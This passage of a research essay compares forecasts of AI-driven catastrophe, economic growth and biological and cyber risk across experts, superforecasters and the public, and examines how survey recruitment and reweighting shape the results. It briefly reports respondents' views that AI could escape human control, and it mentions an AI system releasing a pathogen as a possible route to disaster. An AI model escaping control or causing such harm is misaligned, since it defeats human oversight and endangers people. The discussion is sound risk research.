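LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major risks from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts gave a median probability of 62% to an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. If such an event happened, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. They most often expected it to result from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

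The institute also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, using almost the same definition as the tournament. Participants gave separate estimates for scenarios with slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| AI catastrophe by | Superforecasters, 2022 | AI experts, 2022 | LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
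| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 2% | 10% |

For 2030, the median was more than twelve times as high in the rapid-progress scenario as in the slow one, and for the later dates it was five times as high. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed more about whether a disaster would grow large enough to meet the threshold, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

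The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

Other questions in the wave concerned politics and crime:

- **Authoritarian government.** China and Russia are the only two of the ten largest economies that the Economist Intelligence Unit classes as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three will. Without assuming a scenario, the median expert and superforecaster both expected the number to stay about the same.
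- **Limits on AI releases.** Both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the company had already released them.
- **Cybercrime.** Americans reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

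It is less clear whether the 2022 gap between experts and superforecasters persists. Most of the gap on AI progress has gone, and superforecasters gave the higher estimate for the smaller harmful event. The institute's summary gives medians for catastrophe only from experts, so readers cannot tell from it whether superforecasters still give much lower figures. The smaller gap on AI progress may not extend to catastrophe, because the two groups already differed less on near-term AI progress than on catastrophe in the 2022 tournament.

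The experts' estimates of catastrophe do not seem to have risen since 2022, despite four years of fast progress. Suppose an expert agrees with the table's medians for 2100, gives the slow and rapid scenarios a 25% chance each, and thinks the risk in the moderate scenario lies between the other two. That expert's overall estimate would be between 4% and 8%, compared with the tournament experts' 12%. This range is rough because medians from different questions do not combine exactly. The difference may also come from recruitment, since the tournament drew people who were willing to spend months discussing human extinction, while LEAP invited prominent people to answer questions about AI in general.

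The institute's summary also doesn't split the catastrophe estimates by discipline. LEAP has asked economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy researchers the same question about catastrophe, which few other studies have done. A breakdown of their answers would be the most direct evidence available on how discipline affects risk estimates.

### Economists' forecasts of growth

The fullest published evidence on economists' views is about growth and jobs. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The researchers combined the industry and policy professionals into one group of 52 "AI experts". Participants spent an average of eight hours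 on the survey, far longer than on a LEAP wave.

Most of the economists study either AI or growth and technology. The researchers also invited Nobel laureates and other well-known economists, but only two of those took part. The economists who answered were younger, more often European and less well published than those invited. The researchers reweighted their answers for experience and region.

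The survey used the same three scenarios as LEAP but asked participants for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each one the best match, which avoids the confusion between votes and probabilities. On average, economists gave slow progress 38.6%, moderate 47.4% and rapid 14.0%. Superforecasters were slightly more sceptical, with 45.0% for slow and 12.6% for rapid, while the public gave rapid progress 18.1%. Economists and AI experts in this sample had very similar views on how fast AI will improve. The middle half of economists put rapid progress between 7% and 20%, and the middle half of AI experts between 5% and 20%.

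Participants then forecast economic outcomes, both overall and for each scenario. These were the median forecasts of annual growth in US output:

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
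| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The overall forecasts for the 2020s are almost identical and very close to the recent growth rate of 2.4%. Participants could see that rate as they answered, so some of the agreement may come from this shared starting point. Karger and colleagues suggest it may also explain why the forecasts fall so far short of the explosive growth that some people in the AI industry expect.

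The groups' forecasts diverged when participants assumed rapid progress and looked two decades ahead. In that case, AI experts expected growth of 5.3% a year, while economists expected 3.5%. AI experts also expected higher unemployment (8% compared with 6%) and a smaller share of income going to workers (40% compared with 45%). The economists most often explained their modest forecasts by the slow spread of earlier inventions such as electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to raise productivity.

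This pattern fits the idea that economists and AI specialists differ mainly about how powerful AI would affect the economy. But the sample included only 52 AI experts, and the researchers did not reweight their answers, so the result may not hold for the AI industry or the policy world as a whole. The gap in growth forecasts is also only 0.18 orders of magnitude, much smaller than the gaps in extinction estimates.

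### Whether economists disagree about AI or about its effects

Two economists' growth forecasts can differ because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is or about how much it would raise growth. Suppose both expect growth of 4% if AI progress is rapid and 2% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%. Their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 2.6%, and they disagree only about AI. Now suppose that two others both give rapid progress a 20% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but one expects 3% growth with it and the other 5%. Their overall forecasts are also 2.2% and 2.6%, but they disagree only about economics. A reader who sees only the overall forecasts cannot tell which kind of disagreement produced the difference.

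Karger and colleagues could separate the two kinds of disagreement because they had both scenario probabilities and forecasts for each scenario. They used the law of total variance, which divides the spread of possible outcomes into two parts:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages.

They then divided each part into individual forecasters' own uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters.

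| Source of variation in economists' forecasts | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

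Individual uncertainty accounts for most of the variation. About 98% of the disagreement between economists about growth in 2030 (16.1 of 16.4 points) concerned what would happen within a given scenario of AI progress. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve.

The 98% should be read with caution because it depends on what these economists believed about rapid progress. They thought it was unlikely and expected it to add only about one percentage point to growth, so even a large disagreement about its probability would hardly change a growth forecast. People who expected rapid AI progress to multiply growth tenfold would produce a very different split.

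Forecasters within a scenario also disagree about things that have little to do with AI, such as an ageing population, immigration and trade wars, all of which economists mentioned in their explanations. The calculation therefore shows that disagreement about the pace of AI matters little for these forecasts, but it does not show that the remaining disagreement is all about AI's effects.

Karger and colleagues merged the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, so disagreement about which of the two will happen counts as disagreement within a scenario. This probably matters little, because the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 percentage points apart. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have pictured different things when they read about rapid progress. Judging by the written explanations, most of those who departed from the scenario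 imagined faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

In February 2026 the institute put similar questions to LEAP's separately recruited panel. LEAP participants thought rapid progress more likely than participants in the economic study had, but made similar economic forecasts. Karger and colleagues take the higher probability as early evidence that expectations of AI progress are speeding up. The similar economic forecasts fit their finding that beliefs about the pace of AI have little influence on growth forecasts. But both studies recruited economists in much the same ways, through citation rankings, AI conferences and the same panel of prominent US economists, so the agreement may not extend to economists recruited in other ways.

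### The shortage of catastrophe estimates from economists

Karger and colleagues did not ask for a probability of catastrophe, though a few economists mentioned existential risk in their written explanations as one of several things that might hold back growth if AI progress is rapid. LEAP's summary combines economists with the other experts, so neither study provides a median estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe for economists alone. Growiec and Prettner, both economists, make a theoretical argument that the danger is serious, but it is not evidence of what the profession thinks.

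The growth forecasts are weak evidence of how likely economists think a disaster is. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist gave a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would be below 1.0% a year. If that economist counted economic collapse as a possible outcome, they gave it at most a 10% chance. But someone forecasting growth may assume that there will still be an economy to measure, and a disaster in the 2030s might be followed by normal growth in the 2040s. The 10% limit is also too high to be of much use, since it is consistent with both the superforecasters' and the AI experts' 2022 estimates of extinction risk.

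## Biosecurity and security experts

While economists have mostly forecast growth, biosecurity and security experts have forecast disasters. These are usually far smaller than extinction, such as an epidemic that kills 100,000 people or a year of heavy losses from cyberattacks. Researchers typically ask these experts how much AI would change the chance or cost of such an event.

These figures need converting before anyone can compare them with estimates of extinction. Suppose the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people is 0.3% a year. If it stayed constant from 2028 to the end of 2100, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be

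1 − (1 − 0.003)⁷³ = 19.7%.

That estimate and the 25% that AI safety leaders gave for extinction or disempowerment are similar numbers for very different events. The epidemic could happen without AI, and 100,000 deaths is about one in 80,000 of the people alive today. Converting one estimate into the other would require knowing how much of the epidemic risk comes from AI and how likely such an epidemic is to grow until it kills everyone.

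### The 2025 study of AI and biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The institute recruited the experts from the faculty of leading molecular biology laboratories, a research consortium on engineering biology, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The panel mixed people who probably had a particular reason to worry about AI, such as the workshop attendees, with people who had none, such as the molecular biologists. The institute invited the superforecasters because of their results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

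Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first with no assumption about AI and then under thirteen scenarios about what large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) could do. The median expert gave 0.3% with no assumption about AI, and 1.5% if LLMs could match the best of several expert teams on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting experiments. The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar, but its summary gives medians only for the experts.

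The experts thought safeguards would work well. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that AI companies blocked attempts to get around their models' restrictions and that the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Those measures removed about nine-tenths of the estimated increase over the baseline.

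By April 2025 an LLM had already matched a top team on the virology test, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. The 1.5% estimate may still be higher than the test result alone would justify, because someone who expects AI to pass in 2032 will treat a pass in early 2026 as a sign that AI in general is advancing much faster than expected. It therefore shouldn't simply be taken as the experts' current estimate. If the typical expert's estimates were consistent, they gave an early pass at most a 20% chance, because 0.2 × 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%.

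### A laboratory trial and a second survey

A later survey suggests that news of AI's abilities moves these estimates less than the conditional forecasts implied. In August 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, told the institute about a randomised trial of whether LLMs help novices with laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. The respondents also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether by accident or attack, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage.

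Their median was 0.3%, the same as the baseline in the earlier study, even though an LLM had by then passed the virology test. The panel was different, the question was slightly broader, and some respondents may not have heard about the test, but a fivefold increase should still have been visible.

A quarter of respondents answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200.

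In the trial, 6.6% of the novices who had only the internet completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had LLMs from mid-2025. The difference was not statistically significant. The median forecast had been 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the LLM group. Virologists expected 40% of the LLM group to succeed, while superforecasters expected 16%, but the groups of forecasters were small and the differences between professions were not statistically significant either.

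Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. The answers converged more than extinction forecasts had after months of argument in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, perhaps because the forecasters now had a measured result to discuss. Their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs and only 5% without.

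### The tournament's biorisk experts

The 2022 tournament included questions about pathogens at several levels of severity, so we can see where experts and superforecasters differ. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams counts 14 biorisk experts, two more than the tournament's breakdown by speciality, perhaps because some people fitted more than one category. Six worked in health security, two each in technology policy, infectious disease forecasting and computational biology, and one each in synthetic biology and bioengineering. Eight of the 14 were graduate students.

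The organisers worried that written arguments about the worst pathogens could spread dangerous ideas, so they asked about catastrophe and extinction only in surveys before and after the tournament, and didn't request reasons. The last four rows of the table come from the later survey, which only seven biorisk experts completed. "Natural" here means any pathogen that nobody has genetically engineered.

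| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts | Ratio | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 | 0.41 |
| Natural pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity | 3.63% | 8.14% | 2.2 | 0.35 |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 | 0.57 |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% | 1% | 0.85% | 0.85 | −0.07 |
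| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% | 100 | 2.00 |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 | 0.74 |

For engineered pathogens, the gap grows with the death toll. The medians imply that superforecasters expected about one in 400 engineered pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity to end in extinction, while the experts expected about one in ten. The hundredfold gap on extinction therefore splits into two parts:

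log₁₀(2.6) + log₁₀(39) = 0.41 + 1.59 = 2.00.

About a fifth of the disagreement is about whether a huge engineered pandemic will happen, and the rest is about whether it would kill everyone. This split is rough because it combines answers from two stages of the tournament, and because the median of seven experts is one person's answer.

The gap on extinction also widened during the tournament. Superforecasters lowered their estimate for engineered pathogens by about a factor of ten, while the experts raised theirs slightly. Williams found the same pattern among people who completed both surveys, so dropouts do not explain the widening.

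The groups gave similar forecasts for smaller events. For 2050, the median expert expected 0.5 laboratory escapes that each kill more than 1,000 people, and the median superforecaster expected 0.68. For biological attacks with more than 1,000 deaths, the medians were 3.4 among experts and 2 among superforecasters.

The answers about larger attacks are harder to reconcile. The experts' median forecast was zero biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050, compared with the superforecasters' 0.19. Yet in the tournament data in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the experts gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, by the same date. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates with those for particular routes, or that the experts had other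 routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. Some may also have given the most likely number of attacks, which is zero even for someone who thinks one attack is quite possible.

Williams warns against treating the 14 as representative of biorisk experts, because the tournament recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. In a discussion with readers of Williams's article, the team said it expected the 14 to be more worried than, for example, people at the Global Health Security Conference. It was also unsure what a sampling frame for the field would look like.

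### Cyberattacks

Research on cyber risk tends to break an attack into parts and estimate each one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The result is an expected annual financial loss, which does not directly measure the probability of a catastrophe.

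For one of the nine models, Murray and colleagues ran a Delphi study with nine cybersecurity experts. The experts estimated how each part of the model would change as AI solved harder problems on standard tests of hacking skill. They first worked alone, using a four-step procedure intended to reduce overconfidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes this procedure. They then discussed their main disagreements, with a facilitator's help, and gave a second round of estimates.

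The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100% but a number of attackers has no such limit. They also differed more about more capable AI, and some were far surer of their estimates than others. Modest disagreements also multiply, so two experts who differ by a factor of two in the same direction on each of the four parts differ by a factor of 16, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, on the total. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

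They also used LLMs to simulate panels of experts, and these predicted less total risk than the human panel. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a similar experiment, found that the result depended on the model. A panel simulated by Claude Opus 4.1 gave systematically higher risk estimates than human experts, while one simulated by GPT-5.1 stayed closer to them on the number of attackers and attempts.

LEAP has run a wave on security and geopolitics, but security specialists are not one of its four expert groups, so its group comparisons cannot show how their answers differ from everyone else's.

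LEAP's later wave on major risks shows that forecasts vary less when there is a historical record to draw on. Participants forecasting cybercrime losses had a recent trend to extend, because losses reported to the FBI had roughly doubled since 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert's forecast of losses in 2031 was only about 50% higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress, while the estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high.

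### National security professionals

No published survey appears to report how likely a well-defined sample of national security or cybersecurity professionals think AI is to cause human extinction. The closest is the AI Risk Barometer, which the Institute for Security and Technology launched in October 2025 to survey policymakers, military planners and technical experts. The Future of Life Institute was its partner and supporter, and that institute's campaigning may have influenced who agreed to take part.

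The median respondent's best guess for the arrival of AGI was 2032, close to the AI safety leaders' 2033. LEAP's experts gave a much later date, 2050, on the assumption that AGI arrives this century. A third of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills 10 million people or more.

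If everyone answered that question, the median estimate was below 5%. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance by 2100 to a disaster about eighty times as deadly. The typical security professional therefore seems less worried about mass death than those AI experts were, unless the two groups had very different periods in mind. The published figure doesn't show how much less, because it fits any median between zero and 5%. But people can evidently expect AGI soon without giving a high estimate of mass death.

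### How closely experts and superforecasters agree

The Forecasting Research Institute regards superforecasters and domain experts as fairly closely aligned on the biological and cyber risks of AI. Its 2025 study found similar results for both groups, which offers some support for this view. In the later survey, Parry and colleagues report the outbreak estimates by forecasting accuracy, not profession. The 15 people who predicted the trial best were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, and their median was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. Superforecasters made up two-thirds of that subgroup and two-fifths of the panel, so a very large gap between the professions would probably have shown up in these medians. Murray and colleagues' study cannot be used to test the claim for cyber risk because its human panel included only cybersecurity experts.

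The samples are too small to establish close agreement, though. If the answers in the 2025 study were as spread out as those in the later survey, and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the medians of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters would often differ by a factor of three by chance alone. Even identical medians would not rule out a true gap of about tenfold, which is larger than the eightfold gap on AI extinction in 2022.

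The tournament is better evidence that the type of harm matters, because the same groups forecast events with and without a historical record. To forecast a natural pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, teams usually started from past epidemics. They most often put the historical rate at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Most forecasters then adjusted downwards, mainly because of modern medicine. Superforecasters can use a historical rate almost as well as specialists can, and the two groups' forecasts ended up within a factor of 2.2 of each other.

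For most questions about biological attacks, the historical rate was zero, so participants had to rely on arguments about how hard it would be to engineer a sufficiently lethal pathogen and why any government or group would want a weapon it could not aim. At every level of severity in the table, the ratio of the experts' estimates to the superforecasters' was higher for engineered pathogens than for natural ones.

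Breaking a disaster into familiar steps can partly substitute for a historical rate. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace this method to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor accidents, which estimated the chance of a meltdown from the chances of smaller failures. They point out that it works only when people can identify in advance how a system might fail, which is difficult for general-purpose AI. Specialists and superforecasters who disagree about extinction therefore have neither past cases nor an agreed list of steps to help resolve their disagreement.

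Recruitment may also help explain why the groups' estimates looked closer in the 2025 study. Many of that study's experts came from biology laboratories, while the tournament drew partly on people already concerned about existential risk. But within the tournament, the ratio for engineered pathogens was 2.6 at one threshold and 100 at another. Recruitment cannot explain that difference unless the seven experts who stayed to the end were unusually worried.

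In 2022, the superforecasters' and AI experts' probabilities that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 differed by 0.75 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.90 for extinction. The corresponding gaps for engineered pathogens were 0.57 and 2.00. Most of the disagreement about AI therefore already existed for catastrophes well short of extinction, although by 2026 LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave similar probabilities to a much smaller AI-driven disaster.

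## How recruitment changes who answers

Researchers draw up a list or announce a study, invite people, and end up with those who accept and finish. They lose potential respondents at each step, and the people they lose may hold different views from those who stay.

### Frames and invitations

A sampling frame can change during a study. LEAP began with an initial frame of 1,773 experts in four categories, which Murphy and colleagues expanded to 4,013 to get enough respondents. The results include answers from the people they added, but the team weighted the answers to match the initial frame.

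Invitations differ in how much they reveal about the topic and how much work participants must do. Grace and colleagues described the topic vaguely, but their emails linked to earlier rounds of the survey and named some of the team, so a curious recipient could have guessed that it would cover extinction. The invitation *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* named existential risk in its first sentence, and those who joined faced months of work.

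An invitation that mentions AI risk gives people with strong views on it a reason to accept, but it does not reliably lead to higher estimates. The tournament's AI experts gave a lower median estimate for extinction than the AI researchers gave for the broader outcome of extinction or disempowerment.

### Who joined LEAP

LEAP has the most detailed record of who took part. The expert rows below group people by the source where the team found them. The shares are calculated out of everyone in the expanded frame, so they understate the acceptance rate if some of those people never received an invitation.

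| Group | People in the frame | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economists | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry staff | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy researchers | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Superforecasters | 67 (invited) | 60 | 90% |

About 7% of the invited experts took part, and policy researchers were three times as likely to join as industry staff. Nearly all the invited superforecasters accepted, so self-selection in accepting the invitation could have had little effect on their results. The expert rows add up to 280 of the panel's 339 experts, and many of the other 59 may have been among the 172 people invited on a colleague's recommendation. If most were, people recommended by a colleague were several times as likely to join as people invited from the lists.

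Respondents resembled invitees in some ways. Half had more than ten years of experience, compared with 56% of invitees. Among the top-cited computer scientists, those who took part averaged 120,000 citations and those invited averaged 148,000.

The larger differences were in affiliation. Murphy and colleagues found ties to effective altruism (EA) among 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. They defined a tie broadly. It covered people who had endorsed the movement or identified with it, people who had received funding connected to it or whose employer had, and anyone whose work focused on AI safety or on existential or global catastrophic risks. Many of the people counted may therefore never have thought of themselves as effective altruists. From the two percentages we can work out how much more likely people with ties were to take part:

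(28 ÷ 14) ÷ (72 ÷ 86) = 2.4.

Staff of the leading AI labs, by contrast, made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents, so they were about 40% as likely to take part as other invitees.

The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves and by 4% between the second and third. In the later period, policy researchers dropped out at the highest rate (7.2%) and economists at the lowest (1.7%). The published comparison of respondents with the sampling frame describes the first wave, before most of these losses.

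### What reweighting can correct

Murphy and colleagues corrected for the imbalances by raking, a standard method in opinion polling. Raking adjusts the weights for one trait after another, and repeats this until the weighted panel roughly matches the frame on all of them. They weighted on experience, age, gender, continent, education, EA ties and employment at a top lab. This reduced the share of respondents with EA ties from 28% to 12%, slightly below the target of 14%, and raised the share from top labs from 8% to 16%.

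With only one trait, the calculation is simple. Take a panel of 100 people, 28 with EA ties and 72 without, drawn from a frame where the split is 14% to 86%. Each person with ties gets a weight of 14 ÷ 28 = 0.5, and each of the others gets 86 ÷ 72 = 1.19. If people with ties expect AI to assist with 24% of work hours and the others expect 17%, the average changes very little:

unweighted: 0.28 × 24% + 0.72 × 17% = 19.0%

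weighted: 0.14 × 24% + 0.86 × 17% = 18.0%.

LEAP's real results changed about as little. Murphy and colleagues measured each change in standard deviations, a usual measure of how spread out the answers were. In each of the first three waves, the typical change in the experts' median was zero, and the largest change on any forecast was 0.38 standard deviations.

Those waves covered AI progress, science and adoption, topics on which people with and without EA ties may largely agree. They could disagree far more about catastrophe. If people with EA ties put the risk at 20% and the others put it at 2%, the same weights would reduce the average estimate from 7.0% to 4.5%.

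Reweighting could also move the median. If everyone with EA ties answered above the panel's median, the unweighted median would be higher than 69% of the other respondents' answers (50 ÷ 72), and the weighted median higher than 58% (50 ÷ 86). These two points are almost the same on a question where most answers are close together, but estimates of catastrophe are much more spread out. If the other respondents' estimates formed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, reweighting would halve the median.

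A change of that size could also look small measured in standard deviations. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the answers about extinction or disempowerment had a median of 5% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. A fall in the median from 5% to 2.5% would be only 0.11 standard deviations, well within the range that LEAP found.

Raking also cannot correct for worry that is unrelated to the listed traits. If an economist with no EA ties joined because AI worries them, giving that person more weight makes the panel less representative.

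LEAP's tests for differences between disciplines used unweighted answers. If policy researchers had more EA ties than economists, for example, some of the difference between their answers would come from those ties rather than from their field.

### Nonresponse among AI researchers

Grace and colleagues compared 369 people who answered their survey with 589 who did not. Besides the shortage of industry researchers, they found that women were 66% as likely to respond as the average invitee, people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

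Correcting for these traits would probably not change the risk estimates much, since most of them made little difference to the answers and women were only about a tenth of the people checked. Region may matter a little more. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates on the extinction question, so the shortage of people in Asia may have slightly lowered the overall estimates.

Few people who started the survey skipped the questions about risk. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and nobody could skip the one about the long-run effects of advanced AI.

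None of these checks measures how worried respondents are, and critics of the surveys have focused on that. One reader of the tournament's results noted that the 2022 round of the AI researcher survey had a 17% response rate, and argued that the median would probably fall if every expert answered, because people concerned about AI are more likely to fill in a survey about it. In the 2023 round, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive, so the survey had not mainly attracted enthusiasts, though people can worry about AI without having thought about it at length.

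It is possible to estimate how much this kind of bias could matter. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. Suppose researchers with that view were 2.4 times as likely to respond as the rest, the same ratio as for people with EA ties in LEAP. Their true share among those invited would be

(57.8 ÷ 2.4) ÷ (57.8 ÷ 2.4 + 42.2) = 36%.

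The median for the whole profession would then be below 5%, but more than a third of researchers would still put the risk at 5% or higher. That share would fall to a fifth only if worried researchers were about five and a half times as likely to respond as the others. A bias that strong seems unlikely in a short, paid survey with a vague description, though the public data don't rule it out.

### Affiliation and dropout in the tournament

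Of the tournament's experts, 42% had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

Meetup attendance is a narrower measure than LEAP's, so the tournament's 42% and LEAP's 28% are not directly comparable. LEAP's share would probably have been lower by the tournament's measure, because many people who work on AI safety or have received EA-linked funding have never been to a meetup.

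Hadshar's summary breaks down the AI estimates by expertise and reciprocal score, but not by affiliation. The attendance figures suggest that affiliation could matter a great deal. In the extreme case where every meetup attendee answered above their own group's median, the experts' median would be higher than 86% of the answers from experts who had never attended a meetup (50 ÷ 58). The superforecasters' median would be higher than only 55% of the answers from their non-attenders (50 ÷ 91).

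If every meetup attender gave a high estimate, and the non-attenders in both groups had identical views, spread over a bell curve with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the two medians would be 0.97 orders of magnitude apart. The actual gap on AI extinction by 2100 was 0.90, so affiliation could in principle account for all of it. But some attenders almost certainly gave low estimates, and the 42% attendance figure covers experts of every kind, while the gap concerns only the AI experts. Even a strong link between affiliation and high estimates would leave the cause unclear, since people may attend meetups because they already worry about AI.

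Experts also dropped out at a higher rate than superforecasters. A reader calculated that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters left before the end. Both figures are consistent with the published counts, in which 39 of the 80 experts and 72 of the 89 superforecasters completed all four stages.

The same reader thought the experts who chose to join were already unusual. A four-month tournament suited superforecasters, who are used to spending long hours on forecasting, but it was a stranger choice for a scientist with a full-time job. The scientists who joined may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity. One participant who finished gave more ordinary reasons: a sense of commitment, a wish to see more forecasting in the world, and the money. The openness explanation is plausible, but testing it would require personality data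 on both the people who joined and those who declined.

The evidence about the effect of dropout itself is better. The main results include forecasts from people who later dropped out, so they can be compared with the answers of the 78 superforecasters and 21 AI experts who completed a survey after the tournament.

| AI extinction by 2100 | Main results | Later survey | Change in orders of magnitude |
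|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.225% | −0.23 |
| AI experts | 3% | 2% | −0.18 |

In both groups, the people who stayed gave somewhat lower estimates than the full group, and the ratio between the groups rose slightly, from 7.9 to 8.9. With only 21 AI experts, a few answers could have produced the change in their median. Still, if the gap had arisen because less worried experts left, the AI experts who stayed should have given higher estimates than the full group, not lower ones.

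### An audience at Harvard

The organisers of the March 2026 Harvard event publicised the lecture mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and a bookshop's mailing list, without drawing up a list of people to invite. They advertised it under the title of a book that predicts human extinction. About 180 people attended, by Kestin and Soares's count, of whom 129 completed the survey before the talk and 113 completed it afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match the responses of 89 people across both surveys.

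Before anyone had spoken, the mean estimate among those 89 was 50.5%, calculated from the midpoints of the answer bands. The mean among the AI researchers in 2023 was 16.2%. Some of the difference probably comes from the wording, since being asked to assume unimpeded development should raise the estimate of anyone who expects governments to intervene.

A second question gives a cleaner comparison because three groups answered it in the same wording. The question was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, in words taken from a well-known public statement of 2023. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with about 40% of the 273 Harvard undergraduates a student association surveyed in 2024 and 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The difference must come from the people, the date or the setting. Two years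 of AI progress may have raised agreement everywhere, but probably not from 40% to 93%.

Only four of the 89 were undergraduates, so the two Harvard groups also differed in age and occupation. Within the audience, however, the estimates of the 25 people from universities did not differ detectably from those of the 64 others, who included scientists, people in unrelated jobs and 13 retirees. Groups of this size could have been too small to reveal a modest difference. Still, the scientists, retirees and students who had chosen the same lecture seem to have resembled one another far more than they resembled other people in their occupations.

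### Forecasters from different communities

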